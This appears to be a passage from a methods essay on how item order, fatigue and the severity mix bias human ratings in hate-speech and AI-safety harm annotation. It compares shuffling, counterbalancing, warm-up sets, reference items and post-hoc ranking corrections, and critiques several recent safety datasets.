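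Mignemi and colleagues applied the model to 100 people who each smelled ten odors and rated them on qualities such as pleasantness and familiarity. Some estimates of $\rho_j$ were larger than 1, but even these were compatible with zero, because ten odors per person are too few to estimate an individual's value precisely. The effect of position was clearer. People's ratings distinguished between odors better as they went on, and the measure of this rose from 0.86 for the first odor to about 1.10 around the eighth or ninth. This looks more like the early learning in the translation data than like fatigue.

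Adding terms for an odor's position and the previous odor improved the model's fit by only 13.8 points on a standard index. Changing the assumed distribution of the odors' scores changed the fit by 10 to 22 points, so the 13.8-point improvement is weak evidence that the sequence mattered. The fit improved by about 1,500 points when the model allowed people to have their own reactions to particular odors and let each odor score higher on some questions than others. If hate speech is similar, the main weakness of assuming a single constant severity for each annotator may be that it ignores personal views. Someone may be strict about sexism and lenient about insults to religion, whatever the order of the comments.

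The model also has a consequence for measuring agreement. Suppose two annotators have the same contrast effect $\rho$. The correlation between their underlying judgments of a comment, after correcting for their general strictness, is

$$r = \frac{\sigma^2(1+m\rho^2)}{\sigma^2(1+\rho^2)+\omega^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the comments' scores and $\omega^2$ is the variance of each annotator's personal reactions. The value of $m$ is 1 if both annotators have just read the same comment and 0 if they have read different ones. With both variances at 1 and no contrast effect, the correlation is 0.50. With $\rho = 0.5$, it falls to 0.44 when the preceding comments differ and rises to 0.56 when they are the same. A team that chose its procedure by agreement alone would therefore show everyone the comments in the same order, and the contrast effect would stay in every score.

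## Ordering items and correcting ratings afterwards

A contrast effect that all annotators share can raise their agreement, so a team has to deal with it when ordering the items. The team can show everyone a batch in the same fixed order, draw a separate random order for each annotator (individual randomization), or choose orders in which every item appears equally often in each position and after each of the other items (counterbalancing). If the team shuffles a batch once and shows everyone the result, the order is still fixed.

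### How separate orders shrink the error

In the rating equation, the context term $c_{ij}$ averages zero over all the contexts in which annotators might see item $i$. Let $V$ be its variance, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the context errors of two annotators who rate the same item. The variance of the average over $J$ annotators combines $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{c}_i) = \frac{JV + J(J-1)\rho V}{J^2} = \frac{V}{J}\,[1 + (J-1)\rho]$$

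If everyone sees the same order and reacts to it the same way, $\rho$ is 1 and the variance stays at $V$, however many annotators there are. If the orders are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the variance falls to $V/J$. In practice, annotators who share an order differ in how strongly they react to it, so some of the error averages out. But the variance cannot fall below $\rho V$, which is why much of the order effect in the translation ratings remained after averaging over 15 workers.

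Suppose context errors have a standard deviation of one point, and all other errors, including differences in severity, have a standard deviation of two. The standard error of an item's average rating is then:

| Annotators | Same order for all | Separate random orders |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| 16 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.22 |

Five annotators with separate orders have a standard error of exactly 1. With a shared order, even a thousand would not get there.

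Giving each annotator a different order takes almost no effort, since software can shuffle the items. The main drawback is that annotators will seem to disagree more, as Gailit and colleagues suggest may have happened with their separately shuffled texts. A fixed order is still useful for a qualification test, because everyone sees the items in the same context, so differences between their average ratings better reflect differences between the annotators themselves.

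Counterbalancing removes some effects exactly instead of on average. With four comments, four annotators are enough:

| Annotator | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Four annotators can rate four comments in orders that place each comment once in each position and once directly after each of the others. If all four annotators tire at the same rate, fatigue shifts every comment's average rating by the same amount. But a full set of orders for a batch of 50 comments needs 50 annotators, far more than the usual three to five.

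Rotating the list is not enough, because it balances each item's position but mostly preserves which item comes before it. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) had a language model decide which of four people a text imitated, and presented the four candidates in all four rotations, so that each appeared equally often in each position. Position had very little influence on the model's choices. But rotating A, B, C, D leaves B directly after A in three of the four orders, so for human annotators, most of the contrast between A and B would remain.

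As a compromise, a team with three annotators per item can split a batch of 48 at random into three groups of 16 and show the groups in a different rotation to each annotator, shuffling the items within each group every time. Each comment then appears once early, once in the middle and once late. Its average position typically differs from the middle of the batch by less than three places, compared with eight under plain shuffling. At the rate of decline in Beck and colleagues' tweet data, a shift of eight places changes the share of offensive-language labels by only 0.7 percentage points, so plain shuffling is probably good enough for most teams.

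What a team shuffles also matters. *Pearmut* (2026) describes a tool for evaluating translations. In one of the tool's modes, the organizer sets the order of the items in advance, while the software shuffles the competing translations of each document by default. A report could truthfully call this order "randomized" even if every annotator went through the documents in the same sequence.

### What shuffling leaves in place

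Individual randomization removes only errors that differ from one order to another. Suppose two teams both include the comment "You drive like a drunk goose", which has a severity of 4 out of 10. One team draws an ordinary sample with an average severity of 2. The other adds many threats and slurs, which raises the average to 6. Each team has 100 annotators with separate random orders. If contrast moves a rating away from the dataset's average by a quarter of the distance, the averages for the goose comment might come out like this:

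| | Ordinary sample | Enriched sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the comment | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Contrast with the dataset's mix | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average effect of fatigue | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Effect of the form and scale | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Average rating | 4.6 | 3.6 |

With a cutoff at 4, the comment is labeled toxic in one dataset and harmless in the other. Shuffling has spread the effect of fatigue evenly across comments, but every comment's rating is still 0.2 points lower.

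Comparisons within a dataset are safer than absolute rates. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* makes this argument about its own labels, where one annotator's overall rate jumped between two batches. The items were in random order, so the jump should have affected all groups of papers alike. A shift caused by the mix of comments affects ratings less evenly, because comments in the middle of the scale move more than those at the ends.

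Statistical reweighting does not remove this shift either. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. A risk score steers the daily sample toward likely violations, which makes them 6 to 11 times as common as in a sample based on views alone. The team then estimates the share with

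$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}$$

where $C_i$ is the number of views of item $i$, $p_i$ is the chance of drawing it, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the labeler calls it a violation. Dividing by $p_i$ corrects how much each item counts, but $Y_i$ is still the judgment of a labeler working through a sample full of violations.

At Pinterest a language model does most of the labeling, so contrast effects would mainly affect the people who check part of the sample. Small shifts in their judgments still matter when violations are rare. If 0.1% of views are of violating content and labelers catch all of it, a false positive rate of 0.1% means that half of the apparent violations are false. If labelers become slightly stricter and that rate rises to 0.2%, the measured share of violations rises from 0.2% to 0.3% even though the content is the same.

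### Warm-up sets, reference items and balanced batches

A shared warm-up set can give annotators a similar idea of the scale before their ratings count. Everyone first rates the same ten comments, from harmless to severe, and the team discards these ratings. Mathur and colleagues found that workers rating translations relied less on their previous rating as the batch went on, which suggests that the early ratings are the best ones to discard.

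Ten warm-up comments add 20% to a batch of 50. Rastogi and colleagues paid each DIVE annotator $22.50 for about 55 image pairs, so ten more pairs would have cost roughly $4 per annotator, or $2,600 in total. DIVE did include a tutorial with examples of explicit, violent and biased images. It was meant to explain the categories and let people decide whether to continue, but it may also have shown them how bad the images could get.

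An experiment in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* shows how strongly a few early items can affect later ratings. Fifty online workers saw ten circles one at a time and rated each from 1 to 10 according to which tenth of the set its size put it in. Half saw five small circles and then five large ones, while the others saw the same five large ones twice. The last five circles were therefore identical for both groups, but the first group rated them 8.99 on average and the second rated them 6.78.

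Most of this difference was correct, because the task was to place each circle within the worker's own set. The correct averages were 8 for the first group and 5.5 for the second. Harm annotators usually apply a fixed standard, and their ratings may depend less on what came first. Still, a team that chooses only mild warm-up comments could make annotators stricter from the start. Two teams that want comparable labels should use the same warm-up set, though its influence will fade as annotators get used to the rest of the batch.

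A team can use reference items to measure the shifts that remain. These are the same comments, repeated during a session and included in every batch and dataset. The team doesn't tell annotators the "right" answer, because feedback would teach them how common toxic comments are, as it did with the blood cells. In the second group of the circle experiment, ratings of the repeated circles fell from 7.94 to 6.78, which showed a change of scale within ten items.

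The goose comment could be a reference item for comparing the two datasets. With 100 ratings in each, the difference between its averages has a standard error of about 0.3, so a one-point shift would be easy to detect. The team could then add half a point to comparable ratings in the enriched dataset and subtract half a point in the ordinary one. But a death threat might get a 10 in both datasets and need no correction, so a team needs reference comments at several points on the scale, especially near the middle.

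Five reference comments take up a tenth of a batch of 50. In the translation data, each batch of 100 included 30 quality-control items: 10 deliberately damaged translations, 10 by human experts and 10 repeats. Unremarkable comments work best as reference comments, as they do for hidden repeats. Linked assignments, such as those of Kennedy and colleagues, use shared comments to compare annotators, and the same comments could also connect datasets if the team keeps them unchanged.

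Balancing severity across batches deals with a different problem. By chance, some annotators get a harsher batch than others. Of DIVE's 1,000 pairs, everyone had earlier called 55 unsafe. In a random batch of 50, about one annotator in 20 would get none of these pairs, and about one in 20 would get six or more. With fixed proportions, every annotator would get two or three.

To give every batch the same proportions of mild and severe items, the team has to know roughly how severe the items are before anyone rates them. It can estimate this with a classifier or a small pilot, but if the classifier misses coded threats, some batches may still contain far more of them than others. The proportions should hold only for the batch as a whole. If every ten comments contain exactly three severe ones, annotators may notice and start to expect a severe comment after a run of mild ones. Fixed proportions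 make ratings from different annotators within a dataset more comparable, but annotators still judge each item against the dataset's overall mix, which can distort comparisons with datasets that use different proportions.

Shorter sessions reduce fatigue directly. If the decline in the tweet data was real and steady, the hate-speech rate averaged 1.4 points below its starting level over 50 tweets and would have averaged 0.7 points below it over 25. But with sessions of 25, 9,000 judgments would require 360 sessions instead of 180, and ten warm-up comments in each would add 3,600 ratings instead of 1,800. Without a warm-up, a larger share of the ratings would come from people still learning the scale.

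Some teams limit sessions mainly to protect annotators from distress. *DisaBench* (2026), a set of 525 AI responses labeled for harm to disabled people, capped sessions at 60 to 90 minutes and let annotators skip categories that upset them. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned different session lengths to harm annotators, so the best length is unknown. Skipping a category also changes the mix of items the annotator sees, and the colleague who takes it over gets a harsher batch.

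### Reconstructing the ranking from the scores

If a team has already collected ratings in a fixed order, it might try to correct them. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* proposes a method for people who score items one by one and cannot go back. Its model assumes that they judge each item only against those they have already seen:

$$y_t = \frac{r_t}{t+1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the score of the $t$-th item on a scale from 0 to 1, $r_t$ is its rank among the first $t$ items, counting from the lowest, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random error. The first item has nothing to be compared with, so it always gets 0.5. The study proves that if all orders are equally likely, these scores estimate each item's final rank with the smallest possible squared error.

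Even without random error, such scores can put items in the wrong order. Suppose an annotator sees these five comments:

| Order seen | Comment | True rank | Rank so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild teasing | 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Crude insult | 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Slur | 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Death threat | 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 |
| 5 | Goose comment | 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.33 |

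The goose comment is worse than the teasing but gets a lower score, because the annotator has read three harsher comments in between.

The correction rebuilds the ranking one item at a time. For the $t$-th item, the algorithm finds the rank $r$ for which $r/(t+1)$ is closest to the item's score, and inserts the item at that rank. The goose comment is fifth, so the possible scores are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6. Its score of 0.33 is closest to 2/6, so it goes into second place, just above the teasing, and the final ranking is correct.

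The circle experiments included this order of sizes. Of the 50 workers who saw it, 25 correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had rated them the wrong way round. When the smallest circle came last, 47 of 50 workers remembered and rated the two circles correctly.

The method can also account for a person's earlier experience by treating it as $n_0$ remembered items and replacing $t+1$ with $n_0+t+1$. With ten remembered items, the first new item's score can lie anywhere between 1/12 and 11/12. This is also a good reason to use a warm-up set. As $n_0$ grows, the corrected ranking approaches the ranking by raw scores.

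The correction gave mixed results in tests. In simulations with 100 items that followed the model, the corrected rankings were more accurate than the raw ones when random error was small, especially for early items. With real workers, the correction helped for the two unusual orders of five circles. It also helped when all the large circles came late or when workers saw only large ones, but only if the researchers assumed that workers had prior experience with some items, such as five or ten. When 240 workers together saw every possible order of five circles, the raw scores worked well and the method overcorrected. If a team has already given each annotator a random order, this correction may make the ranking worse.

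Its assumptions fit harm ratings poorly. An annotator who reads a death threat first will not give it a middling score, because the form describes the top of the scale and everyone has heard of death threats. In the model, this knowledge counts as extensive prior experience, which leaves little to correct. The method also needs fine-grained scores. A single rating on a five-point scale cannot show where a comment ranks among 50, and a batch may contain 30 harmless comments that have no meaningful ranking.

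The model allows for only one true ranking, but annotators may sincerely disagree about whether a sexist joke is worse than a vulgar insult. It also leaves out anchoring on the previous item and the influence of scores already given. The result is a ranking, so a team would still have to decide where in it to set the cutoff for toxicity.

The study recommends the corrected ranking as an additional aid rather than a replacement. A harm team could use it to find comments whose corrected and raw ranks differ greatly, then show them to new annotators in a different order. This seems sensible for old data whose items were shown in a fixed order, particularly if the annotators were beginners and used a 100-point scale.

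### Order and mix in recent safety data

DIVE's method of assigning items is better than a fixed order. Rastogi and colleagues divided annotators into 30 groups by gender, age and ethnicity. For each group, they shuffled the 1,000 pairs and split them among its members, about 50 each. Each pair therefore appeared in about 30 batches, alongside different pairs in each. This should turn most sequential effects into random error, and it prevents one demographic group from determining a pair's label.

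DIVE's groups are also easier to compare with each other because they all judged nearly the same pairs. But the mix of pairs was unusual, so the average harm ratings are hard to compare with those of the original collection.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a training method that rewards models for being as helpful as safety rules allow, instead of teaching them simply to refuse. For each of 2,000 prompts about illegal behavior, three to five reviewers saw two anonymous responses side by side in random order. They rated the safety of each from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), then chose the more helpful one and the one with the better overall balance. GPT-5 Thinking, trained with the new method, averaged 2.59 for safety, compared with 2.46 for the older model o3. In a more controlled comparison of two otherwise similar models,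 the averages were 2.57 and 2.51.

This design protects the comparison between models well. If reviewers favor the response on the left, each model benefits about equally often. The same person also rates both responses after the same earlier prompts, so a tired or strict reviewer affects both.

Random placement does not remove contrast between the two responses, however. Suppose each rating moves away from the other response by a share $k$ of the difference between them. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the ratings that the responses would get alone, the measured gap is

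$$[s_1 + k(s_1-s_2)] - [s_2 + k(s_2-s_1)] = (1+2k)(s_1-s_2)$$

With $k = 0.1$, the gap of 0.13 between the two released models would be about 0.11 if reviewers had judged the responses separately. Contrast of this kind can exaggerate a difference but not create or reverse one, so it does not undermine the finding that the newer model was safer. The individual scores are less reliable. For example, reviewers saw o3 (2.46) and the refusal-trained model in the controlled comparison (2.51) alongside different models, so the small difference between their scores means little. Yuan and colleagues do not state how many prompts each reviewer judged or in what order. Showing reviewers some responses alone would reveal how much the pairing affects the scores.

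*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent example of individual randomization. In this study, 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to answer each of 150 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person saw the prompts in a separate random order. If context typically moved a single rating by ten points, averaging over 100 people would leave an error of about one point in each prompt's mean. Everyone rated all the prompts as a single batch, so there were no differences in severity between batches.

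The shared context still matters. Li and colleagues chose 64% of the prompts from the middle of the harm range and only 2% from its two ends. The form gave an example for each end of the scale: a question about the weather for 0 and a request for help with child trafficking for 100. These examples may have kept annotators from stretching the scale to fit the prompts, but the study did not test a form without them.

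Annotators also answered 60 questions, including some about their morals, values and empathy, then took a two-minute break before rating anything. The questionnaire was much less personal than the conversations that raised harm ratings in the experiment by Munir and colleagues. But if it made annotators more alert to harm, it did so for all 100 of them, and shuffling the prompts could not remove that effect. Giving half the annotators the questionnaire after they had finished rating would have tested for it.

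*PluriHarms* also includes six prompts that everyone rated, three plainly harmful (average rating 92.0) and three plainly harmless (6.6). Li and colleagues used them to check their data. Another team could reuse them as reference items, but they are so extreme that their ratings might stay the same even if ratings of borderline prompts shifted by ten points. A few prompts with average ratings near 50 would be more useful.

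Reference items matter most when a study follows models over time. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares harm ratings of eight model releases in two phases, with 17 annotators in the first and 12 in the second. Each phase had 2,904 responses, and annotators did not know which model had written them. If newer models write fewer severe responses, annotators could rate the remaining ones more harshly, which would hide part of the improvement. The second panel may also be harsher or more lenient than the first. Mixing some first-phase responses into the second panel's items would measure the combined effect.

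Small audits cannot rely on averaging. In *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), one annotator judged how concretely harmful 700 words were in connection with dangerous requests, and a second judged 100 of them. The instructions advised working in batches to avoid fatigue but did not mention the order of the words. For the other 600 words, $J$ is 1, so the context error keeps its full variance $V$ even in a random order. A random order would still prevent a gradual drift from affecting one type of harm more than another.

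### What a dataset should publish

Anyone who wants to test for order effects needs more than the final labels. A harm dataset should include:

- every individual rating, with anonymous codes for the annotator, batch and session
- the position of each item for each annotator, counting warm-up, control and skipped items
- the time of each rating, measured from the start of the session, so that breaks are visible
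- whether annotators shared an order, and how the team produced it
- how the team chose the items and what mix of severity each batch contained
- the complete form, including the examples, the starting position of any slider and all earlier questions
- which items gave feedback, and what the feedback was
- the text and ratings of all reference items

*Who and What?* points out that annotators may represent a population well across a whole dataset but not within a single batch. Without batch codes, which are easy to overlook, a reader could mistake the views of an unrepresentative panel for an effect of the items it saw, or the reverse.

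With separate random orders, a researcher could use these data to run the regression that Mathur and colleagues applied to consecutive ratings, taking the average of other annotators' ratings of each item as its true value. *PluriHarms* has 15,000 ratings, enough to estimate the effect of the previous item with a standard error of about 0.008 standard deviations. An effect as small as the 0.030 found for translations would be nearly four standard errors from zero.
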